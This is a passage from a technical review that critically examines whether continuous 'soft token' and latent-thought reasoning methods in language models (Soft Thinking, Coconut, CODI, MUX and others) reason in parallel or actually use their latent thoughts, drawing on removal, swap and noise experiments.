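To rule out lopsided mixture weights as the explanation, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues built mixtures in which every token had an equal share. In one experiment they drew tokens at random from the vocabulary of Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. In the finished model, entropy dropped sharply in the last layers however many tokens were mixed, while in a copy with random parameters it stayed near its maximum. The drop appeared gradually across the checkpoints.

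They conclude that pretraining on next-token prediction teaches the model to commit to one token. That would fit their finding that small models trained from scratch on graph puzzles show signs of superposition. But the entropy result is weaker evidence than it seems. An untrained network predicts the next token almost at random whatever its input, so high entropy doesn't mean that it has preserved the mixture. A trained network can also be confident about the next token without having picked out one of the tokens it received.

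Their other experiment with equal weights is more useful because it compares the mixture with its own top token. On QwQ-32B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, they took the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens at each step and weighted them equally. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave almost the same reading for the mixture as for the top token alone. Since the weights no longer favored any token, this suggests that the network discards the other tokens. For ordinary soft tokens, however, the difference between the mixture and its top token was larger at the first and last layers than in the middle, and the last layer determines the next token.

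QwQ solved 94.0% of MATH500 with three equally weighted tokens at each step, compared with 96.8% with the usual weights and 97.1% in ordinary text. It also used about 5,400 tokens per problem, up from about 4,000 with the usual weights. Equal mixing therefore did some harm, but much less than one would expect if the two less likely tokens had had two-thirds of the influence on the model. One possible explanation is that the model can identify the top token without the weights, because it can still attend to the earlier text, which already suggests which token belongs there.

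### What training does to a mixture

In one test from *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026), a vector made of half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky" fills the gap in a question about what color something is. If the model's answers matched these proportions, it would answer red half the time, and green and blue a quarter of the time each. Averaged over six such sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the probability of the majority color was 99.5%.

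The main experiment used 1,000 questions with two-word mixtures, such as whether a blend of "rocket" and "turtle" is fast or slow. Let h(w) be the hidden state when the first word has weight w. Backour measured how far this state lies along the line from the second word's state, h(0), to the first word's, h(1):

α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

If the network preserves the mixture, α(w) equals w. If it simply switches from one word to the other at the halfway point, α jumps from 0 to 1 there. A summary score gives 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for the switch. For every trained model, Backour also tested five copies with the same architecture and random weights. The scores at the last layer include these:

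| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

This control is better than the Pythia one because the score depends on where the mixture ends up relative to its two ingredients, not on the model's confidence. The architecture causes some of the distortion, and training adds a good deal more. Larger models preserve mixtures less well, so a better base model won't necessarily make Soft Thinking more parallel.

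The questions push the model towards a single answer. If a mixture is mostly "rocket" and the question is whether it is fast or slow, "fast" is a sensible reply. A model might treat a mixture of two possible next steps in a proof differently, but Backour didn't test that.

### How a small lead grows

Even a network that preserved mixtures perfectly would run into trouble at the next step. Suppose the final hidden state for a mixture lies exactly in proportion between the states for A and B. The output matrix is linear, so the token scores are in proportion too. But softmax then exponentiates them, and the result is a weighted geometric mean of the two predictions:

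q(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w × q_B(y)^(1−w)

This differs from the ordinary average that Soft Thinking needs, and the method feeds the result back in at every step. Backour works out what happens when there are two branches. Let w be the weight on branch A and u = 2w − 1, so that u runs from −1 (all B) to 1 (all A). Then:

u_next = tanh((b + L u) / 2)

L measures how strongly the two branches disagree about what comes next, and b measures any preference they share. When b is zero and L is above 2, the branch with more weight gains at each step until it has nearly all the weight, but when b is zero and L is below 2, every mixture drifts towards an even split.

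At L = 4, each branch gives its own continuation a probability of 98.2%. If branch A starts with 60% of the weight, its share rises to 69%, 82%, 93% and 97% over the next four steps. An ordinary average would have given 59.6% after the first step. At L = 1, each branch gives its own continuation only 73.1%, and branch A's share falls from 60% to 55%, 52% and 51%. A share that starts at 40% also approaches 50%, so the information about which branch had more weight disappears.

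Backour counts both outcomes as failures of the feedback loop, but the second is partly unavoidable. At L = 1, an ordinary average would also fall from 60% to 54.6% in one step, because two branches with similar predictions become hard to tell apart. The runaway lead, by contrast, is caused by the softmax.

To test which case applies in practice, Backour ran the two branches separately through Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B for 50 steps and mixed only their output scores. L was mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. Mixtures that started just above and just below an even split moved quickly to opposite ends. Dividing the scores by a temperature lowers L, but once L fell below the threshold, the lead washed out instead of running away. Backour proves that with many candidates, a correction that holds the mixture steady can need nearly as many numbers computed from the context as there are candidates.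 A single fixed adjustment is therefore unlikely to work.

Coconut avoids this particular loop because it feeds back the hidden state without going through softmax. It can still lose candidates inside the network.

### Adding random noise

If Soft Thinking loses accuracy because it acts like greedy decoding, adding randomness should help. Wu and colleagues tried this with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds a random number gᵢ to the log-probability of each token before calculating the mixing weights:

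yᵢ = exp((gᵢ + ln pᵢ) / τ) / Σₖ exp((gₖ + ln pₖ) / τ)

The gᵢ come from the Gumbel distribution, so the token with the largest gᵢ + ln pᵢ is exactly a random draw from p. The temperature τ controls how much of the other tokens remains in the mixture. As τ approaches zero, the mixture becomes a single sampled token.

With Gumbel noise, the highest-weighted token in a mixture is an ordinary random sample. A model that follows only that token should therefore perform about as well as it does with sampled text, so its score can recover without any parallel reasoning.

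The results are close to that. On the DeepSeek model, noise raised Soft Thinking's average from 72.13% to 79.55%, but sampled text already scored 78.50%, so about 6.4 of the 7.4 points gained only closed the gap with sampled text. With noise, Soft Thinking averaged 83.04% on QwQ, against 82.35% for sampled text, and 83.41% on Skywork, against 82.99%. Another kind of noise, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, also brought the scores roughly back to the level of sampled text.

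The remaining advantage of about one point or less could come from the extra tokens in the mixture, though Wu and colleagues also chose the temperature after trying seven values. The individual benchmark scores for QwQ and Skywork average 83.6% and 84.6%, not the published 83.04% and 83.41%. Both models also have the same score of 67.67% on the science benchmark, and one of those entries may be a copying error. It would be unwise to read much into the small differences.

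Wu and colleagues argue that soft tokens may have advantages other than parallel reasoning, since a mixture carries more information than a single token. They don't claim that noise makes the model reason in parallel. The obvious control would keep the same noise but feed in only the token with the largest weight in each mixture. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the mixing.

### Averaging several random draws

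*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness differently. At each step it draws K tokens (usually three) independently from the model's probabilities and combines their embeddings into one input. When one token has nearly all the probability, the draws are usually identical and the input is an ordinary token; otherwise the input is usually a mixture. The probability of a step is the product of its draws' probabilities, which makes the method easy to train with reinforcement learning.

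They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The averages below are for the larger model on six benchmarks, with one attempt per problem:

| Method | Trained with reinforcement learning? | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | no | 35.8 |
| Gumbel soft tokens | no | 40.3 |
| Multiplex Thinking | no | 40.5 |
| Sampled text | yes | 37.7 |
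| Multiplex Thinking | yes | 41.6 |

The text baselines also use random sampling, so restoring randomness can't explain this gain. On AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, going from one draw per step to two raised the trained model's accuracy from 44.7% to 49.6%. This makes Multiplex Thinking a more interesting case than plain Gumbel noise.

Response length is a serious rival explanation. Tang and colleagues cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, which is very short for these models. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 10.2% on AIME 2024 under that limit, but 30.6% when Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, let it write about 16,200 tokens per problem. Any method that shortens the reasoning will therefore do well under this limit, and Multiplex Thinking did produce shorter responses during training. When Tang and colleagues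 gave the untrained text model 5,120 tokens, its average rose from 35.8% to 39.6%, closing most of the gap to the untrained version of Multiplex Thinking, which scored 40.5%.

The shorter responses might indicate that each input carries more than one token's worth of reasoning, but they might also come from sharper sampling. By default, Multiplex Thinking weights each token by its probability times the number of times it was drawn. Suppose it draws three times from two candidates with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model follows only the token with the largest weight. One draw of the likelier token (0.7) outweighs two draws of the other (0.6), so the model follows the likelier token whenever it is drawn at least once. The chance of that is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, compared with 70% in ordinary sampling.

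But sharper sampling doesn't explain everything. A simple average of the three draws, which would raise the 70% in this example only to 78%, gave nearly the same accuracy. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved about 55% of the problems at least once, while the text version leveled off at around 40%. Sharper sampling should make the attempts more alike, which would narrow that gap. This suggests that mixtures let the model reach solutions that sampled text rarely finds, at least within 4,096 tokens. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the model finds them by following several paths in a single run. Testing that would require replacing each mixture in a finished run with one of its tokens and seeing what changes.

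### Reinforcement learning with soft tokens

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to use mixtures, but it needs varied attempts to learn from. GRPO, a common method, generates several attempts at each problem and makes the better ones more likely. Plain Soft Thinking produces the same attempt every time, so GRPO has nothing to compare. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds Gumbel noise to the soft tokens so that the attempts differ, and its training objective uses the probability of the noisy scores instead of the probability of a chosen token.

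Koriagin and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. They also tested their own variant, Soft Latent Thinking, which replaces the output vocabulary with a smaller learned set of vectors during reasoning. The table gives average accuracy with one attempt, then the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
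|---|---|---|
| Written text, no further training | 58.1 / 83.2 | 25.8 / 56.3 |
| Written text, GRPO | 61.3 / 82.4 | 32.6 / 55.3 |
| Soft tokens, SofT-GRPO | 61.4 / 85.2 | 32.8 / 57.1 |
| Soft Latent Thinking | 57.3 / 86.2 | 26.6 / 60.7 |

SofT-GRPO beats ordinary GRPO by only 0.1 or 0.2 points with one attempt, but by 2.8 and 1.7 points with 32. Soft Latent Thinking scores four to six points below ordinary GRPO with one attempt, but is the best of all with 32.

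This pattern suggests that the attempts vary more, so at least one is more likely to be right, which is also how Koriagin and colleagues explain it. If one vector held several lines of reasoning and the model could pick the right one, single attempts ought to succeed more often too. Ordinary GRPO tends to reduce this variety, and after training with it, both models solved fewer problems in 32 attempts than they had before. Soft tokens with noise seem to prevent some of that loss.

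Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found much the same in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025). They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason for hundreds of tokens with mixed embeddings, or soft tokens, to which they added noise. These models matched models trained to reason in ordinary text when given one attempt at each problem, and beat them when given 32. But the best results came from training with soft tokens and using ordinary text at test time. Since the models then had no mixtures to reason with, the benefit must have been in the trained weights.

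Supervised training gives a similar result. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) trained Gemma2-2B on worked solutions but blended each correct token's embedding with a soft token made from the model's own prediction. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.7% to 48.5%. When the trained model ran with soft tokens instead of ordinary text, accuracy fell to 43.3%, even though it had seen mixtures throughout this training.

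The mixtures may not have mattered much during training either. When Fahes and colleagues blended in only the model's most likely token, it scored 48.4% on GSM8K, compared with 49.3% for their best soft-token version, which used the five most likely tokens. The difference was larger on MATH, a harder set of problems (13.8% against 16.2%), but the scores varied by more than a point between training runs.

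### Mixing the tokens of one step

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) uses mixtures as a training target. It feeds back hidden states, as Coconut does, so the model never receives a soft token as input. During training, each latent token passes through the output matrix and softmax, and the loss penalises any difference between the result and a weighted mixture of all the tokens in one written step.

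For the step 5 + 3 = 8, the target contains all five symbols. The default weights shrink by a factor of 0.9 from each symbol to the next, so "5" gets about 24%, "+" 22%, "3" 20%, "=" 18% and "8" 16%. The decreasing weights record the order. With equal weights, 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 would have the same target. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that suitable weights make it possible to recover the whole step exactly, even if a symbol repeats.

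On GSM8K, MUX scored 48.1% with GPT-2, ahead of CODI at 43.7% and written reasoning at 44.1%. With Llama-3.2-1B it scored 56.7%, ahead of CODI at 55.6% but behind written reasoning at 61.6%. MUX was the best latent method in all 32 combinations of model, training data and test set.

These arithmetic results are good evidence for compression, but they are little evidence for parallel reasoning. The symbols in the mixture are successive parts of one calculation, whereas superposition would need alternatives, such as wug and zug. A MUX model could do very well on GSM8K by carrying out the ordinary written solution in fewer positions.

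Suleymanzade and colleagues also tested two search problems, where alternatives do matter. In one, the model gets a list of integers and has to put a plus or minus in front of each to reach the smallest total that isn't negative. For 3, 5 and 9, the answer is 9 − 3 − 5 = 1. In the other, a yes-or-no version of the Game of 24, the model has to determine whether five cards, taken in order, can make 24 by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

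| Method | Signed sums (%) | Game of 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| Written chain of thought | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Coconut | 92.8 | 78.6 |
| CoT2, another continuous method | 98.9 | 85.0 |
| MUX | 99.6 | 88.7 |

The model had only one latent token for each level of the search, too few to try the possibilities one after another. Neither noise nor more varied attempts can explain these gains, so this remedy comes closest of all to showing parallel reasoning. Suleymanzade and colleagues also prove that a sequence of latent tokens could carry every state reached at one level and use them to find those at the next.

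That proof shows what is possible, but a trained model may work differently. The direct-answer scores suggest that its layers can do part of the search while processing the question. The numbers in these problems are also small enough for some of the arithmetic to become routine. Showing that the model uses several candidates would require changing one candidate inside a latent token and checking that only the answers that depend on it change.

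## Removing the latent thoughts

The removal test checks whether a trained model's answers change when its latent thoughts are removed. It makes sense to run it before looking for candidates inside a latent thought, since the model may not need the thought at all. The test requires no retraining and no theory of how the vectors store information.

### Stopping early

Coconut and CODI normally produce six latent thoughts before an end marker switches them to writing the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end marker early, after zero to five thoughts, and compared each early answer with the one the model gave after all six.

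They used two measures. The **first match** is the smallest number of thoughts at which the early answer equals the full-run answer. The **stable match** is the smallest number after which further thoughts no longer change the answer. Suppose a model gave these answers to the problem about 600 employees:

| Latent thoughts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 540 | 420 | 360 | 240 | 360 | 360 | 360 |

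The first match comes at two of the six thoughts (33%). The stable match comes at four (67%), because the third thought changes the answer to 240 and the fourth changes it back to 360. If the model had answered 360 at every length, including with no thoughts, both values would be zero.

Both measures compare the model with itself, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer also gets an early match. For comparison, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the same test on models that write out their reasoning, removing one complete step at a time. The table gives the average first match and then the average stable match, as percentages of the full reasoning.

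| Base model and task | Written reasoning (%) | Coconut (%) | CODI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 98.1 / 99.3 | 54.4 / 69.0 | 44.2 / 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 92.0 / 97.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 89.3 / 90.6 | 19.5 / 22.5 | 30.9 / 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA | 71.1 / 74.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.7 |

On ProsQA, the GPT-2 Coconut model gave the same answer to each of the 500 test problems whether it used zero latent thoughts, six, or any number in between. The Llama figures have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is what you would get if one problem needed one thought. On ProntoQA, all the latent averages were below 1%.

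On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut's answer settled after about four of its six thoughts on average with GPT-2, and after one or two with Llama. Results varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations above 30 points.

The models that write out their reasoning look far more dependent on it than the latent models do, but part of that difference comes from the format. The last written step usually contains the answer (600 − 240 = 360), so a model that loses this step has to compute the answer itself, whereas the latent models had no written answer to copy even with their latent thoughts intact.

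A model could also keep the same answer while becoming more confident in it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this by measuring the probability of the answer the model gives with all its latent thoughts as they varied the number of thoughts. On ProsQA and ProntoQA, that probability stayed close to one on average, even with no thoughts, and the probabilities of other answers hardly changed. On GSM8K, the probability of the full-run answer rose as the model got more thoughts.

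### Accuracy with and without thoughts

Aswal and colleagues removed all six thoughts at once and measured accuracy. They tested Coconut, CODI and their two controls: the pause model, which has extra positions but no feedback, and the Coconut model with the shuffled curriculum.

| Model | GPT-2, ProsQA (%) | GPT-2, GSM8K (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
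| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause positions | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Shuffled curriculum | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 51.7 → 49.4 |

On ProsQA, removing all six thoughts cost the GPT-2 Coconut model exactly one problem out of 500. On arithmetic it lost 391 problems that it had solved with its thoughts and gained 21 that it had missed, out of 1,319. CODI's drop on GPT-2 was smaller but still large. (The appendix gives its score without thoughts as 24.8%, slightly below the 25.6% in the main table.)

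Rizvi-Martel and colleagues scored ProsQA by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two options in the question, instead of letting it write its answer freely. GPT-2 with Coconut, in a single training run, got 99.0% both with and without its latent thoughts. Three SmolLM2 models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, did at most one percentage point worse without them (three of 300 problems).

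This scoring method avoids penalising a model for writing the right answer in the wrong format. But it counts an answer as correct even if the model only slightly favours the right option, so the score can stay the same while the model becomes less certain.

The paper's conclusion still lists GPT-2's accuracy without thoughts as 96.6%, apparently from an earlier version of the test. Its appendix also covers 17 of the 500 test problems that the model solved with its thoughts but not without them. On these, the logit lens gave the correct answer only about 25% to 35% of the probability among the puzzle's categories, far less than usual, so the thoughts may help in a few hard cases.

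Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent thoughts in Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. The last two supervise the thoughts more directly than the first two. SIM-CoT trains each thought so that a decoder can reconstruct the matching written step from it. CoLaR averages the representations of every few consecutive tokens in the written solution (five in these experiments) and trains the thoughts to match the averages.

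On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with the number of latent thoughts for all four methods. With no latent thoughts, CODI on Llama still got about 30%, while CoLaR fell almost to zero. On ProsQA, accuracy barely changed for Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, even with no latent thoughts, but CoLaR fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between the two options.

CoLaR's drop to 50% on ProsQA shows that the flat curves there aren't inevitable. The drop is also better evidence of dependence than CoLaR's near-zero score on arithmetic. A model that scores 50% is probably still naming one of the two options but can no longer tell which is right, whereas a near-zero score on arithmetic could mean that the model no longer produces a sensible answer at all. Cui and colleagues credit CoLaR's stronger supervision, but that can't be the full explanation, because SIM-CoT also supervises every thought and its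 ProsQA curve stayed flat.

FLaRe, from *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), also seems to depend on its thoughts. Flow matching turns random noise into a useful vector through a series of small adjustments. Accuracy fell when the part of FLaRe that produces the answer received only the question.

### How a model could solve ProsQA in one pass

A model can solve ProsQA problems without any of the three to six steps they nominally require. One possible explanation is a shortcut like the one Dilgren and Wiegreffe found for the related ProntoQA. Their shortcut solves every ProntoQA problem by starting from the name in the question and repeatedly moving to the category with the most links of its own.

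In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpus links to two further categories and lorpus to only one, so the rule picks vumpus. Repeating this eventually leads to numpus, the category with the property the question asks about. Categories with more links also appear more often in the text, so a model could follow the rule by counting words, without doing any logic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that trained models use this trick or claim that it works on ProsQA.

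A model could solve ProsQA in one pass by tracing the links as it processes the question. In the problem about Tom, the path runs from terpus through brimpus to lempus. An early layer could combine the first two links, so that the internal vector for Tom also carries "brimpus", and a later layer could add "lempus". If each layer joined two stretches of path found by earlier layers, the length of path covered would double with each layer, and three such layers would be enough for the longest paths. In practice the model would probably need more, because the statements come in no helpful order and each position can attend only to earlier text, but GPT-2 has 12 layers.

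The model may not even need the path, because it only has to choose between two options. In the ProsQA problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe print, most of the categories belong to either a group around Tom or a group around Sally, so working out which group each option belongs to might be enough to answer the question.

Other experiments suggest that one-pass solutions are hard to learn. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) trained transformers to decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. They were perfect with written steps, but without them did no better than chance except on very small networks. The networks had 5 to 35 points, and an average ProsQA problem has 23.

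Short paths and a constant choice between two options make ProsQA easier. Coconut also trains the model on worked solutions before removing them, and that training accounts for most of its lead over answering directly.

The model's internal states are also consistent with a one-pass solution. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the logit lens to the fine-tuned GPT-2, the correct answer was already the leading category at the first reading and stayed there. They conclude that the model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it through the latent thoughts. They call this a shortcut, but removing the latent thoughts can't show whether the single pass relies on a surface cue or traces the links correctly.

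### Backup routes

A model that stays accurate without its latent thoughts might still use them when it has them. In the puzzle about Rex, a model might normally get from wug to blicket in its latent thoughts, but also be able to do so while processing the question. It would then still answer correctly with the thoughts removed, so the removal test would show no effect.

Aswal and colleagues raise this objection against earlier claims that models bypass their thoughts. They cite research showing that language models often have several circuits for the same behavior, and that one can compensate when researchers disable another. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude only that the thoughts aren't necessary on ProsQA, and say the model might still do some kind of search when it has them.

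This is possible for ProsQA, but the removal results give no evidence for it. The answer probabilities barely changed as thoughts were added, so any second route would have to agree with the first almost perfectly and add almost no confidence. Settling the question requires keeping the thoughts in place and changing their contents.

### What else removal changes

Removing latent thoughts may lower accuracy for reasons other than the loss of information in the vectors. Removing six thoughts also removes six positions where the model could compute, and it leaves an input unlike those used at the end of training.

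The pause model on Llama feeds no hidden states back, yet removing its extra positions cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 26.8% to 3.9%, a slightly larger drop than Coconut's on the same base model. A large drop on arithmetic therefore doesn't show that a model's accuracy comes from feeding hidden states back.

The scores without thoughts are also poor estimates of what a network can do in one pass. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, a Llama model trained only on direct answers got 30.1% on GSM8K, but Aswal and colleagues' Llama Coconut model got 12.1% without its thoughts. On GPT-2, the scores were 16.8% for direct answers and 7.7% for Coconut without thoughts. Coconut's curriculum trains the model to answer immediately only on arithmetic problems with very few steps, so its low scores without thoughts are unsurprising.

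The end marker complicates results in the other direction. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) formally describes it as a trigger that switches the model into answering. During the last stage of Coconut's training, the answer always follows this marker. The model may therefore learn to do much of its computation at the marker itself, where it can attend to the whole question and use every layer. Inserting the marker early would then trigger that computation even with no thoughts before it.

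So the model still does some computation after the question when it has no latent thoughts. On ProsQA the answer is also a short sentence, such as "Tom is a lempus", and the model gets another pass for each token before the word that matters. A flat curve shows that the latent thoughts add little to this other computation, but it doesn't show that the model had the answer by the last word of the question.

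### A model that does better without its thoughts

Removing the latent thoughts from the shuffled-curriculum GPT-2 model raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 30.8% to 39.1%. If removal only took away what the thoughts contribute, this would mean that the thoughts had lowered accuracy.

A likelier explanation is that the model wrote out the solution steps when it was given no latent thoughts. The shuffled curriculum had kept giving it practice at the early stages, in which it writes some or all of the solution. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the GPT-2 model that always writes its reasoning. The two Llama scores are also close, at 49.4% and 53.3%.

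The ProsQA result also fits this explanation. GPT-2 is bad at writing out ProsQA solutions, and the shuffled-curriculum model fell from 96.0% to 91.8% on that task without its latent thoughts. Aswal and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it would be easy to check by reading what the model writes after the end marker.

If the model wrote out its reasoning when its latent thoughts were removed, the test compared latent reasoning with written reasoning and didn't measure how well the model answers without reasoning. Experimenters can prevent this by making the model begin its final answer immediately, or detect it by counting the tokens it writes before the answer.

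The results also suggest comparing answers to individual problems, as well as overall accuracy, when the thoughts are removed. On GPT-2, the model solved 74 arithmetic problems only with its thoughts and 184 only without them. On Llama, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by just 2.4 points but changed the outcome on 12% of the test set, with 95 problems going from right to wrong and 64 from wrong to right. For the ordinary GPT-2 Coconut model, removal changed the outcome on only one ProsQA problem in 500. A small change in accuracy is much better evidence that thoughts don't matter when the individual answers also stay the same.

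Latent thoughts can do harm in ordinary latent models too. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied six arithmetic models based on Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT. On some problems, the models had the correct answer at an early stopping point but a wrong one at the end. Always stopping at the first correct answer would raise accuracy, but that requires knowing the answer in advance and counts any lucky guess along the way as correct.

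Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small predictor to estimate the remaining benefit of further thoughts from the hidden states so far. They then used this estimate, rather than the correct answer, to determine when the model should stop. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, this raised GPT-2 Coconut's accuracy from 71.7% to 78.9%, the largest gain in their tests. Across the tests, it also cut the number of latent steps by up to 29%.

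This helps explain the gap between first match and stable match. Some of the changes in between correct a wrong answer, but others overturn a right one. An accuracy curve shows only the net effect, so it can look flat even though the thoughts keep changing the answers.

### Needed by one model, no gain in another

The arithmetic results appear to conflict. Removing Coconut's thoughts on GPT-2 lowers its accuracy by 28 points, so the thoughts seem essential. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a GPT-2 model to answer in three modes, and its latent reasoning was no more accurate than its direct answers.

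Unlike the three-mode experiment, removal measures how much a finished model depends on the latent thoughts it was trained to use. A model that has only ever answered arithmetic problems after several latent thoughts may do badly without them, even though it might have learned to answer just as well directly. The three-mode model's training also rewards immediate answers, and whatever the model learns from this is available in latent mode as well.

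The same reasoning explains why the drop on Llama is so large. Without its thoughts, Coconut loses 21 points on GSM8K, but in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, a Coconut model beat a separately trained direct-answer model by less than six points. Most of the 21-point drop seems to occur because the network hasn't learned to answer without latent thoughts, though it could have, and much less of the drop seems to come from losing something that only latent thoughts can provide.

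Neither experiment measures the benefit cleanly. Removing the latent thoughts exaggerates it, because the model has had little training in answering immediately. The three-mode comparison may understate it, because the combined training damaged latent reasoning on arithmetic. The pause model avoids both problems, since it is trained separately and keeps its extra positions at test time. Coconut scores six to nine points higher than the pause model, and this gap is probably the best available estimate of how much feeding the hidden states back helps on these problems.

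## Replacing the latent thoughts and planting misleading cues

A replacement test, unlike removal, keeps the latent positions and changes only their contents. The experimenter can fill them with noise, zeros, the same vector for every problem, or the latent thoughts from a different problem.

In the problem about 600 employees, suppose the latent thoughts carry 180 and 60, the numbers of people who got promotions and bonuses, and the model needs both to reach 360. If an experimenter replaces these thoughts with those from the crossword problem, which carry 30 and 40, the model should get the answer wrong. If it still answers 360, it didn't need to get 180 and 60 from the latent thoughts.

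A swap like this tests whether the model depends on the content of the latent thoughts, meaning their information about the particular problem. The model could instead depend on the interface, meaning the presence of a familiar kind of vector sequence between the question and the answer, whatever it contains. Those positions allow more computation and may also signal that the answer comes next.

In ordinary language models, an interface can help without carrying any content. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that performance can improve when the prompt includes filler tokens, the same meaningless sequence for every question. The size of the gain depends on the filler tokens used, and the best choice varies by model. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) traces the idea to 2024 work on pause tokens.

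Removal and swapping are most useful together:

| Removing the thoughts | Swapping in another problem's thoughts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | The model doesn't use the thoughts |
| harmful | harmless | It needs the interface but not the content |
| harmful | harmful | It uses the content |
| harmless | harmful | It can manage without the thoughts, but they affect the answer when present |

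The last row describes a model with a backup route.

A harmless swap shows only that the model didn't need the particular vectors it had fed back. The positions may still contribute, because the layers there can attend to the question and compute, as they do in a pause model.

### Very large noise

Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent representations after the latent reasoning finished and before the model answered. For comparison, they added the same kind of noise to the token immediately before the answer in a written chain of thought. Each cell gives accuracy without noise and then with it.

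| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K (%) | GPT-2, ProsQA (%) | GPT-2, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 99.40 → 99.40 | 36.97 → 20.61 | 97.80 → 89.00 | 34.09 → 3.79 |
| CODI | 100.00 → 99.60 | 55.57 → 27.45 | 80.80 → 80.80 | 43.59 → 8.87 |
| SIM-CoT | 100.00 → 97.60 | 56.03 → 10.08 | 80.60 → 75.60 | 42.23 → 7.05 |
| CoLaR | 98.20 → 60.92 | 25.23 → 3.32 | 77.52 → 46.80 | 18.44 → 2.84 |
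| Written chain of thought | 90.60 → 0.40 | 61.74 → 0.03 | 81.00 → 0.00 | 43.56 → 0.08 |

(An appendix gives 97.80% for GPT-2 Coconut on ProsQA with noise, where the main table has 89.00%, so that drop may not be real.)

The noise was enormous. Cui and colleagues drew each coordinate from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. The typical length of such a vector is 100 times the square root of the number of coordinates:

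- GPT-2: 100 × √768 ≈ 2,770, against an average latent thought of length 24.42
- Llama: 100 × √2048 ≈ 4,530, against 44.08

So the noise was over 100 times as long as the thought it covered. Even along the thought's own direction, the noise had a typical size of 100, about four times the thought's full length on GPT-2, so very little of the original content could survive.

This makes the ProsQA results convincing where accuracy doesn't change. Llama Coconut got 99.40% both with its thoughts intact and with heavy noise added to them, so it can't have depended on their contents. However, the description mentions noise in "the latent token" without making clear whether every thought received it. If only the last one did, the model could still have used the others.

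A fall in accuracy is much harder to interpret, because an input vector 100 times too long can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to missing information. For example, CODI on GPT-2 still got 25.6% on arithmetic when Aswal and colleagues removed its latent thoughts altogether, but only 8.87% with Cui and colleagues' noise. The two teams may have tested different copies of the model, but a gap that large suggests that much of the damage came from the noise itself.

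The comparison with written reasoning has the same weakness in a more extreme form. On ProsQA, a model guessing between the two options without its reasoning would score about 50%. The written-reasoning models scored 0.40% and 0.00%, so they had mostly stopped giving either option. The noise hit only one token, so they also still had the rest of the written solution. In the latent models, an undisturbed end marker separates the thoughts from the answer. In the text models, the noisy token may have been the position from which the model had to predict the answer, and noise there would ruin the output however little the model relied on its reasoning. A fairer comparison would replace all the written steps with those from another problem and leave the marker before the answer unchanged.

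CoLaR's results on ProsQA are easier to interpret. Its accuracy fell close to chance, as it did in the removal test, so the model probably still gave well-formed answers but needed the content of its latent thoughts to get them right.

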